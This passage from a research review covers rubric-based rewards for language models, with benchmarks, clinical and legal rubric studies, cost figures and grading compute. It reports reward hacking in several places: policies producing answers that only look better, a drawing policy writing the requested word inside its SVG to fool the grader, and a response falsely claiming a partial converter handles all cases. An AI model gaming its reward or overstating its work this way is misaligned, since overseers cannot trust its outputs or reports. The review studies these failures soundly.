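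The models also had to write their criteria from the instruction alone. Shen and colleagues found that GPT-4o did far better on JudgeBench when it saw sample responses first, so the models in *RubricBench* wrote their rubrics at a disadvantage. The human annotators also worked from the instruction alone, although reviewers later spot-checked some of their rubrics against other model responses.

Still, misleading pairs matter more in training than their share of ordinary data suggests, because a policy trained to raise its score tends to produce responses that look better than they are. The benchmark's filter was designed to keep such responses.

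### What models leave out

One instruction in *RubricBench* asks for generic Java code that converts SQL database queries into queries for MongoDB, a different kind of database, and handles "all the cases". No reasonable program can do that. The human-written rubric requires the response to say so, state which subset it supports and write code for that subset. The model-written rubric requires the code to handle all cases, and to use a particular software library and programming pattern that the user didn't mention.

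One response offers a partial converter but claims that it handles everything, while the other explains the limits and proposes a narrower solution. The human-written rubric favours the second, honest response, but the model-written rubric rejects it as incomplete.

In another example, a user writes "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewards a response that asks for the rate. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours a response that assumes 3% and calculates a result. Using the model-written rubric as a training reward would teach the policy to invent missing information.

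In both cases, the missing criterion is something users expect but don't state in the instruction, which Chen and colleagues call an "implicit-expectation" rubric. The models were weakest on safety, where a good rubric often has to require a refusal. Gemini-3-Flash judged 25.3% of the safety pairs correctly with its own criteria and 91.3% with the human ones, though there were only about 80 such pairs.

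*RubricBench* also compared criteria from five automatic methods with the human lists. The methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. The best, CheckEval, starts from high-level criteria that people chose. Depending on the method, 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. The paper calls these hallucinations, but that term is too strong because it would include sensible criteria that the annotators left out. The results do show that the methods and the annotators selected criteria differently. Three of the methods wrote more than 13 criteria per prompt on average, while most human rubrics had four to six.

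Perfectly written rubrics wouldn't bring judges to 100% accuracy. Even with human-written rubrics, most judges got about one pair in six wrong. In one case, the judge marked a response as failing the requirement for complete, usable code, but chose it anyway for its better explanation.

### Why clinicians and models agree more on clinical notes

Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, report much closer agreement between human and model rubric writers. They studied Hyperscribe, a product that turns recorded medical appointments into updates to a patient's chart, using 823 cases, 736 of them real. Two clinicians each wrote a rubric for every case, and o3 wrote a third.

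For each of seven versions of the product, the team generated ten notes per case and ranked them by their score on each rubric. They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of notes that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a tau of 0.42 means that two rubrics agree on the order of 71% of pairs.

| Product versions | Two clinicians' rubrics | Clinician's and o3's rubrics |
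|---|---|---|
| First four | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| Last three | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

By the last three versions, o3's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as another clinician's did. About two-thirds of the gap closed because the clinicians' rubrics agreed less with each other. As the notes improved, their median score rose from about 84% to 95%, so they differed less and were harder to rank.

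Shah and colleagues attribute the rest to improvement in the model-written rubrics. That is doubtful, because o3 wrote only one rubric per case, 823 in all, and the team apparently kept using the same ones while the notes changed. Clinicians had written their criteria after comparing several Hyperscribe notes for the same case, and they had to revise each rubric until it reliably scored their favourite note above the one they liked least. Some of their criteria may have targeted flaws that later notes no longer had.

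Several features of the study also make agreement easier than on *RubricBench*. Every rubric had to include one criterion on completeness and one on not repeating the existing chart. The clinicians' rubrics had a median of five criteria, so much of each rubric was shared by design. The task was to record faithfully what was said, so the transcript gave o3 most of what a good note should contain. The ten notes hadn't been selected to mislead anyone, and some were presumably better than others in ways that any reasonable rubric would detect.

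The clinical study also set a lower standard than *RubricBench*, which tests whether a rubric leads the judge to the preferred response in each pair. The o3 rubrics only had to agree with a clinician's as often as another clinician's did, roughly 70% of the time. Two rubrics can also agree for different reasons, as Shah and colleagues point out, and no separate panel checked which ranking was right. Several of the study's researchers work for Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe and paid for the clinicians' rubrics.

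The study compared rankings of notes within each case. Ranking whole systems would be easier still, because errors average out across cases. If a rubric picks the better system's note only 55% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 823 cases will pick the better system 99.8% of the time. Averaging does not correct a mistake that the rubric makes in every case, such as favouring whichever system writes longer notes.

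A rubric's success at ranking systems is weak evidence that it will work as a reward, because a reward has to distinguish between similar responses to a single prompt.

### Giving the model better material

Revising the criteria a model drafts can improve its rubrics. Recursive rubric decomposition (RRD), a method from Shen and colleagues in February 2026, splits broad criteria and removes duplicates, and it improved GPT-4o's judging on JudgeBench. But splitting a criterion about code quality into five narrower ones wouldn't by itself produce a missing criterion about feasibility.

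*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) instead gives the model expert-written rubrics for similar prompts. For each HealthBench prompt, a search system finds the 20 most similar prompts in a training set, and Qwen3-14B uses their physician-written rubrics to write a new one. In the main test, a smaller Qwen model graded physicians' responses to 300 prompts, once with the generated rubrics and once with the physician-written ones. The table shows how closely the two sets of scores agreed in rank, where 1 is perfect agreement.

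| How Qwen3-14B wrote the rubrics | Rank correlation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 0.426 | −0.035 |
| With randomly chosen expert rubrics | 0.466 | 0.397 |
| After supervised training on expert rubrics | 0.457 | 0.287 |
| After GRPO training to resemble expert rubrics | 0.331 | 0.134 |
| With expert rubrics for similar prompts | 0.545 | 0.408 |
| Physicians' own rubrics, for comparison | 1 | 0.366 |

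Retrieval worked better than either kind of training, but a correlation of 0.545 still leaves a lot of disagreement.

The negative average in the first row is odd, since physicians wrote the responses. A published example suggests one cause. In it, a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. Given no examples, the model wrote ten criteria, five of which deduct points for good behaviour. One deducts 4 points if the response "does not downplay the urgency" of complications.

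The positive criteria total 17 points and the negative ones −17, so a response that does everything right scores zero. A response that gives all the recommended advice but also commits all five faults gets full marks. Used as a reward, this rubric would train the policy to be dangerous. The bicarbonate rubric has a less serious version of the same mismatch between wording and weight.

With retrieved examples, the model made this mistake in only one of its five negative criteria. Random examples raised the average score almost as much, so any correctly signed examples may be enough to prevent most such errors. Examples from similar prompts seem to help more with content. The generated rubrics missed 56% of the physicians' criteria without examples and 41% with retrieval.

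Retrieval also made the rubrics more repetitive. In the childbirth example, the rubric rewards advice to transfer the patient and penalises failing to stress the transfer, which counts the same point twice. Removing duplicates, as RRD does, would be a natural addition.

Dhole didn't train a policy with these rubrics, but similar retrieval had already improved training in ORBIT. Both methods get more use out of existing expert rubrics, but they need a collection from the same field to start with.

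### Learning criteria from expert writing

Experts have published far more good writing than rubrics. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses that writing to teach a model what to reward. In the paper's main task, a model receives an academic paper with one section missing and must write that section at about the original length. The published section is the expert example.

The Meta researchers first tested whether existing judges could recognise the experts' work. Without a rubric, the judges preferred the model's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote the section and judged it. The model's section scored higher every time with rubrics produced from instructions that GPT-5.6 wrote.

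The first rubrics were long checklists of the paper's claims, methods and results. A model could score well by summarizing the whole paper in one section, while the human author lost points for leaving out details that belonged in other sections. The same bias toward presence-based criteria made these rubrics do worse than no rubric.

Li and colleagues address this by revising the instructions for writing rubrics rather than the individual rubrics. At each step, an optimising model receives the current instructions, the average score gap between human-written and model-written sections, and examples where the model's text wrongly scored higher. It then proposes new instructions meant to widen the gap in the human's favour. A length limit keeps it from simply adding more requirements.

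On sections from five held-out papers, the gap moved from −4.2 to +2.76. The revised rubrics reward concise writing, careful selection of material and staying within the section's purpose. Once the instructions are finished, a model can use them to write a rubric for a new paper without an expert's version of the missing section, whereas Gunjal and colleagues' method needs a reference answer for every prompt.

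The team then trained Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO on 2,244 examples from 561 papers. After one round, they learned new rubrics that distinguished the improved policy's writing from human writing, and trained again. On a third set of rubrics, used only for evaluation, the policy's score rose from 8.4 to 9.6, with GPT-5.6 as the judge and human writing fixed at 10. Claude 5.5 Opus, a much stronger general model, also scored 9.6.

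In a blind comparison, the researchers preferred the trained model to the untrained one by 16 to 2 on sections written for their own papers, and by 19 to 1 on story continuations. These margins are large, but the samples are small and the judges had developed the method. Comparing the trained model with the untrained one also doesn't show how much the learned criteria added over ordinary rubrics.

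Another result suggests that the learned criteria don't always transfer to a new judge. When GPT-5.6 applied the second set of rubrics, it scored eight of the ten models tested, including the untrained Qwen3.5-27B, above the human authors. The approach also assumes that the human text is better. If a published section is mediocre, the optimiser will still search for criteria that favour it, and may settle on signs of human authorship that have little to do with quality. Li and colleagues tell the optimiser to avoid "superficial tells", but the instruction doesn't guarantee that it will.

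### Testing the claim for expert curation

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent claim for expert-written rubrics. All four authors work for Surge AI, which sells human-made training data. Their experts wrote 1,000 prompts about tasks such as scheduling and business writing, with 10 to 40 criteria for each. The team trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 of these prompts, using GPT-5-mini as the grader and the share of criteria met as the reward.

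| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComplexConstraints, held-out prompts | 57.9% | 73.4% | 15.5 |
| AdvancedIF | 28.2% | 36.6% | 8.4 |
| MultiChallenge | 41.1% | 51.2% | 10.1 |

AdvancedIF, an instruction-following benchmark from Meta, has its own prompts and expert rubrics, so the 8.4-point gain does not come only from learning Surge's style. MultiChallenge tests multi-turn conversations, although all the training prompts were single-turn. The result comes from a single training run, and Mehta and colleagues say that the rough size of the gains is more reliable than the exact values.

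The experiment did not include a run on the same prompts with model-written rubrics, so it is unclear whether the gain came from the experts' criteria, their unusually demanding prompts, or reinforcement learning on instruction following in general. Model-written rubrics produced a gain of similar size on IFEval in Weng and colleagues' experiments, although with far more prompts.

Mehta and colleagues offer two indirect comparisons. The first is with RIFL, a method from the team behind AdvancedIF that combines human-written prompts with synthetic rubrics and gained 6.7 points on that benchmark. The starting models and training procedures were different, and Mehta and colleagues call the comparison "suggestive rather than controlled". The second is the 27-point gap from *RubricBench*, which is a gap in judging accuracy on difficult pairs. Of the studies discussed here, only Gunjal and colleagues'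 trained policies on both kinds of rubric. It found almost no difference when the model writing the rubrics had seen a reference answer.

The experts' process also combined several steps that a model could partly copy. Before writing criteria, the experts read several model responses and restated what the user was trying to achieve. They then tested each criterion by editing a response so that the correct verdict changed, and checking that the grader's verdict changed too. One criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the grader flagged the phrase "his heart", so the expert reworded the criterion to specify poetic alliteration.

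For a fair test, researchers would train the same policy on the same 900 prompts, using model-written rubrics that had gone through these checks. They would also run each condition several times and have people who hadn't seen either set of rubrics evaluate the results.

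## Reports from practice on use, labour and cost

Developers rarely publish figures on the price or quality of expert-written rubrics. Some describe in their technical reports how they use rubric rewards, and a few research teams have published what they spent on writing rubrics and grading.

### Released models trained with rubrics

DeepSeek's 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3.2 describes using fixed rules to score reasoning and agent tasks, and a language-model judge with a separate rubric for each prompt to score general tasks. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes a model that grades itself by comparing pairs of its own responses. It uses core criteria for how the assistant should behave, rules against reward hacking, and criteria that human annotators wrote for particular kinds of instruction. Moonshot also keeps training the grader on tasks with checkable answers so that its judgement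 improves along with the policy.

Baichuan-M2, the medical model in the ORBIT comparison, learned from simulated consultations in which one model played the patient and another wrote criteria for the conversation. Ant Group's Rubicon project assembled more than 10,000 rubrics, written by people, models or both, but trained on only a little over 5,000 examples. The team reported an average gain of 5.2% on open-ended benchmarks, but when Weng and colleagues retested Rubicon-Preview, they found it had become worse at following precise instructions.

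DeepSeek and Moonshot changed many parts of training at once, and neither published results for a version trained without the rubric reward. Their reports are good evidence that two large developers considered the method worth using at scale, but they don't show how much the rubric reward contributed, or whether a preference reward model would have done as well on the same prompts. A developer might also choose rubrics because they are easier to revise than a reward model, even if the resulting policy is no better.

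### Yuanbao Search

Tencent has published more detailed evidence from a product with live users. *From Relevance to Utility* (Lu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company used rubrics in Yuanbao Search, which finds web pages and gives a few of them to a language model that writes an answer. Tencent used the rubrics to train the three components that choose the pages, not the model that writes the answer. A retriever finds about 1,000 pages, a ranker narrows them to about 20, and a selector keeps three to eight.

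Each rubric lists what the chosen pages should contain for one query and which defects they should avoid. ChatGPT, Claude and GLM separately answer the query using live web search. A language model extracts criteria from the three answers and merges them. It then reads the 15 pages that the existing search system ranks highest and makes the criteria more specific. For example, it might replace "performance" with a particular speed gain over the previous generation of a device. The rubric-writing system checks figures, names and time-sensitive claims against search results before keeping a criterion.

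The team tested these rubrics on 2,000 pairs of page sets that people had already compared. The reward model agreed with the human choice 68.7% of the time without a rubric and 79.3% with one. Removing the negative criteria lowered agreement to 72.8%, the largest drop from removing any one component. Giving all criteria equal weight barely changed agreement, which was 79.0%.

Tencent then tried the new components on 5% of its traffic for 14 days. For a sample of 1,000 queries, annotators compared answers from the old and new systems without knowing which was which. The result was the number of wins minus the number of losses, divided by the number of comparisons:

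| Change to the existing system | Net share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| New retriever | 0.40% |
| New ranker | 3.94% |
| New selector | 4.82% |
| All three | 8.52% |

The last figure, which Lu and colleagues describe as an 8.52% improvement in answer quality, means that the new system won about 85 more comparisons than it lost in every 1,000. That is a worthwhile gain for a mature product, but it doesn't measure how much better the answers were. The retriever's gain is about four comparisons in 1,000, too small to put much weight on, although the team reports it as statistically significant.

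The test also doesn't show that rubrics caused the whole gain, because the new components differ from the old ones in training data and methods too. The old ranker had learned mainly from users' clicks, and the old selector from other records of their behaviour. In an offline test, supervised training on a stronger model's choices raised the selected pages' average usefulness score from 9.45 to 9.70. Reinforcement learning with the rubric reward reached 9.68 on its own, and adding a step that imitates the best of each group of attempts raised that to 9.73. Most of the improvement was therefore possible without reinforcement learning, but not necessarily without rubrics, since the stronger model's choices also relied on them.

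### What a rubric costs to write

Published prices for rubrics cover different amounts of work. In the clinical-notes study by Shah and colleagues, 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months and produced 3,108 accepted rubrics (3,060 according to a table in the same paper). At $100 an hour, each accepted rubric cost about $29.50.

For that price, the clinicians wrote the rubrics and also read each case, picked the best and worst notes, and reviewed the scores. They created 5,797 rubrics, but the study accepted only those that reliably scored the clinician's favourite note above the least favourite, and it used only 1,646 of those. Dividing the whole cost by the number of rubrics used gives about $56 per rubric.

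The 823 rubrics from o3 cost an estimated $14 in total, or about $0.02 each. None of them had to pass the same test, so the two prices aren't directly comparable. If half of the o3 rubrics had failed, the writing cost per valid rubric would still be under $0.04. But a clinician would first have to read and rank the notes for the test, which would cost far more than writing the rubric.

Legal rubrics cost more because each one involved more people and more writing. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the survey by Chen and colleagues) is a benchmark of open-ended questions about Chinese law. Legal practitioners and doctoral students who had passed the national legal qualification exam wrote a reference answer and a rubric for each question. Three experts worked on each of the 872 questions, and each expert earned $44.10 to $73.50 per question, depending on difficulty.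 The total was about $154,000, or $177 per question.

After quality checks, the benchmark kept 649 questions with 12,337 criteria. The total cost comes to about $237 per question kept, or $12.50 per criterion. Part of that cost was for the reference answers, which Chen and colleagues don't price separately.

In *RULER*, Ran, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the largest itemised bill for model-written training rubrics. They trained a model to draw pictures by writing SVG, a code format for vector graphics. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote rubrics for 30,737 prompts at a total cost of $2,013.12, or $0.0655 per prompt. That cost includes an example picture it drew for each prompt before writing the criteria. The rubrics made up less than half of its output, so they would cost less on their own.

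| Who wrote the rubric | What the price covers | Typical number of criteria | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Case review, ranking of notes, writing and validation | 5 | $29.50 |
| Legal experts | Three rounds of work, including a reference answer | 19 | about $177 |
| o3, for the clinical cases | Writing only | 4 to 6 | $0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, for drawings | Writing and an example picture | 6 | $0.0655 |

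At these prices, rubrics for a dataset the size of RaR-Medicine (20,166 questions) would cost about $595,000 from clinicians, $3.6 million from legal experts and $1,300 from Claude. At either human price, a developer would probably buy expert rubrics for a small part of the training data and use models for the rest. Shah and colleagues recommend a similar mix for evaluation, using expert rubrics to check the cheaper ones.

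The published figures are limited evidence about the wider market for this work. The $100 clinical rate is used to convert hours into dollars and doesn't show what a typical rubric writer earns. The legal payments are for finished work, with no record of the hours it took. Some of the evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest, such as Surge AI.

### Is a separate rubric for every prompt worth the price?

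Ran and colleagues also trained the same model, Qwen3-8B, with one rubric for all prompts, which avoids writing a separate one for each prompt. GPT-5-mini then scored the drawings from 0 to 1 using that rubric.

| Training reward | Illustrations | Icons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.432 | 0.395 |
| Combination of three older image metrics | 0.464 | 0.262 |
| Shared rubric | 0.660 | 0.591 |
| Separate rubric for each prompt | 0.693 | 0.683 |

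Most of the gain came from the shared rubric. Separate rubrics added 0.033 for illustrations and 0.092 for icons, even though the test used the shared rubric and should have favoured the policy trained on it. The separate rubrics look like good value at about $2,000. At the clinicians' price, the same set would have cost more than $900,000, and choosing it over the shared rubric would have been much harder to justify.

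In a blind comparison on 150 prompts, people preferred the fully trained model's drawing 122 times and the untrained model's 14 times, with 14 ties. The comparison didn't include the model trained on the shared rubric, so the evidence for the value of the separate rubrics comes from GPT-5-mini's scores.

### The recurring cost of grading

A developer can write a rubric once and reuse it, but has to grade every new response. In the RLCF experiments from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, grading took four days on eight H100 GPUs, or about 768 GPU-hours. Training the policy on the results took about three hours on the same number of GPUs, or about 24 GPU-hours, so grading used about 32 times as much GPU time as training.

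If an H100 costs $3 an hour, grading all 130,000 instructions costs about $2,300, or less than two cents each. RLCF uses DPO, so this grading is done only once. Sampling far fewer than 25 scores per item could lower the cost and, according to the paper, would reduce accuracy only modestly.

With GRPO, grading continues throughout training. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 4,000 HealthBench prompts for 500 steps, with 32 prompts in each step and four responses to each prompt. That makes 64,000 responses to grade and, with an average of 11.35 criteria per prompt, about 726,000 verdicts. The grader can return all the verdicts on a response in one request, but it still has to check each criterion.

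Revising the rubrics during training adds to the cost. Zhang and colleagues' own method, CoCA, makes saturated criteria stricter and unreachable ones easier, then regrades the responses on the revised criteria. It discards the revisions after each update, so a prompt that comes up again starts with its original rubric and may need new revisions. CoCA also generates four extra responses with the rubric in the prompt to test what the policy can do with guidance.

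The table compares CoCA with fixed rubrics and with Rezaei and colleagues' OnlineRubrics. The average covers HealthBench-Hard and two other medical tests.

| Method | Responses per prompt | Hours for 500 steps | HealthBench-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubrics | 4 | 25.0 | 41.9 | 52.0 |
| Fixed rubrics | 8 | – | 45.5 | 53.6 |
| Fixed rubrics | 12 | – | 46.9 | 54.5 |
| OnlineRubrics | 8 | 59.7 | 45.3 | 53.1 |
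| CoCA | 8 | 51.4 (estimated) | 46.9 | 55.0 |
| CoCA | 12 | – | 48.9 | 56.7 |

Both revision methods score higher than fixed rubrics with four responses per prompt, but training takes at least twice as long. Part of their advantage comes from generating more responses. With eight responses per prompt, fixed rubrics score slightly higher than OnlineRubrics. Even if doubling the number of responses doubled training time, the fixed-rubric run would take about 50 hours, nearly ten fewer than OnlineRubrics. On this evidence, a developer using OnlineRubrics might do better to keep the original criteria and sample more responses.

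In the same comparison, CoCA with eight responses beats fixed rubrics by 1.4 points on average and would probably take a similar amount of time. It also reached a slightly higher score on HealthBench-Hard in half the steps, though this saved only about 10% of the time. CoCA scored 42.2 after 250 steps and 22.5 hours, while fixed rubrics scored 41.9 after 500 steps and 25 hours.

These hours depend partly on the grading service. Zhang and colleagues used an outside model for grading, and its response times and limits on simultaneous requests caused part of the delay. A company running its own grader might see a smaller difference between the methods, but it would still pay for the extra computation.

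Training a cheaper grader can reduce the recurring cost. Tencent's team considered it impractical to have a strong model judge every pair of query and web page, so they had a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model label a limited set of pairs using the rubrics. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reproduce those labels and used it to label millions of pairs.

Another option is to do the difficult work when writing the rubric. In *RubiCap*, Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026; not the Focal Reward team) trained a model to describe images in detail. Five image-reading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, describe each image, and Gemini then writes the rubric. The rubric states what a good caption should mention, so a 7B language model can grade the captions without seeing the image. This grader is cheap to run, but it can detect an invented object only if a criterion or the rest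 of the caption reveals it.

### More rubrics, more fields and harder tasks

When people say that rubric writing "scales", they may mean that it can produce more rubrics, cover more subjects, or handle tasks too difficult for the writers to judge. The cost figures mainly support the first claim. Models can write tens of thousands of rubrics for a few thousand dollars, although they often omit criteria that people consider important. More training material can also help, as it did in the ORBIT experiments. With tens of thousands of rubrics, the cost of grading is likely to be a tighter limit than the cost of writing.

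In *LEXRUBRIC*, legal experts agreed on standards for eight recurring situations, such as urgent deadlines, missing facts and answers that depend on jurisdiction, before writing rubrics for individual questions. A developer extending rubrics to another profession would need equivalent standards, and asking a model for more criteria would not be enough. *LEXRUBRIC* shows that experts can write such rubrics for law, but because it is a benchmark, it does not show whether training on them produces better legal advice.

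A new field can also give the policy shortcuts that people working only on medical or legal answers would have no reason to expect. Ran and colleagues tried a stricter rubric for drawings, which focused on structure and dropped the style criteria. The policy began writing the requested word inside the picture, which made the subject easy to recognise even if it wasn't drawn well. A specific penalty for readable text didn't stop this, and the score for illustrations fell from 0.693 to 0.536.

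Huang and colleagues argue that models are a natural way to write image criteria at scale, because people find writing criteria even harder than writing captions. They cite no measurement of this difficulty. Their results show that the method can work well beyond text-only questions. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the trained 7B model's win rate against its untrained version was 20.8 points above the 50% baseline on one dataset and 14.4 points above it on another.

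Their rubric writer also illustrates the problem with harder tasks, because it accepts a detail as correct only if at least three of the five image-reading models mention it. This protects the rubric from one model's mistake, but it also means the policy gets no credit for a real detail that fewer than three of them mention. The policy can still outperform an individual model by combining details that most of them mention, and the trained 7B model received more first places than a 72B model in a blind ranking.

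Quality checks have a similar limit. The *LEXRUBRIC* team scored answers from three Qwen3 models of different sizes and looked for defects in a rubric when the scores clearly contradicted the expected order. This works as long as the larger model usually gives the better answer. It cannot show whether the rubric would recognise an answer better than any of the three models could write.

Clinicians in the study by Shah and colleagues also had trouble writing criteria that separated the best and worst notes for a case, and one described the task as finding "a distinction without meaningful difference". If an expert can't tell which of two answers is better, the study's validation test has no correct order to check against. Paying for more hours would help only if the expert could use them to find out, for example by running an experiment or waiting to see what happens to a patient, and none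 of the prices above includes that kind of work.
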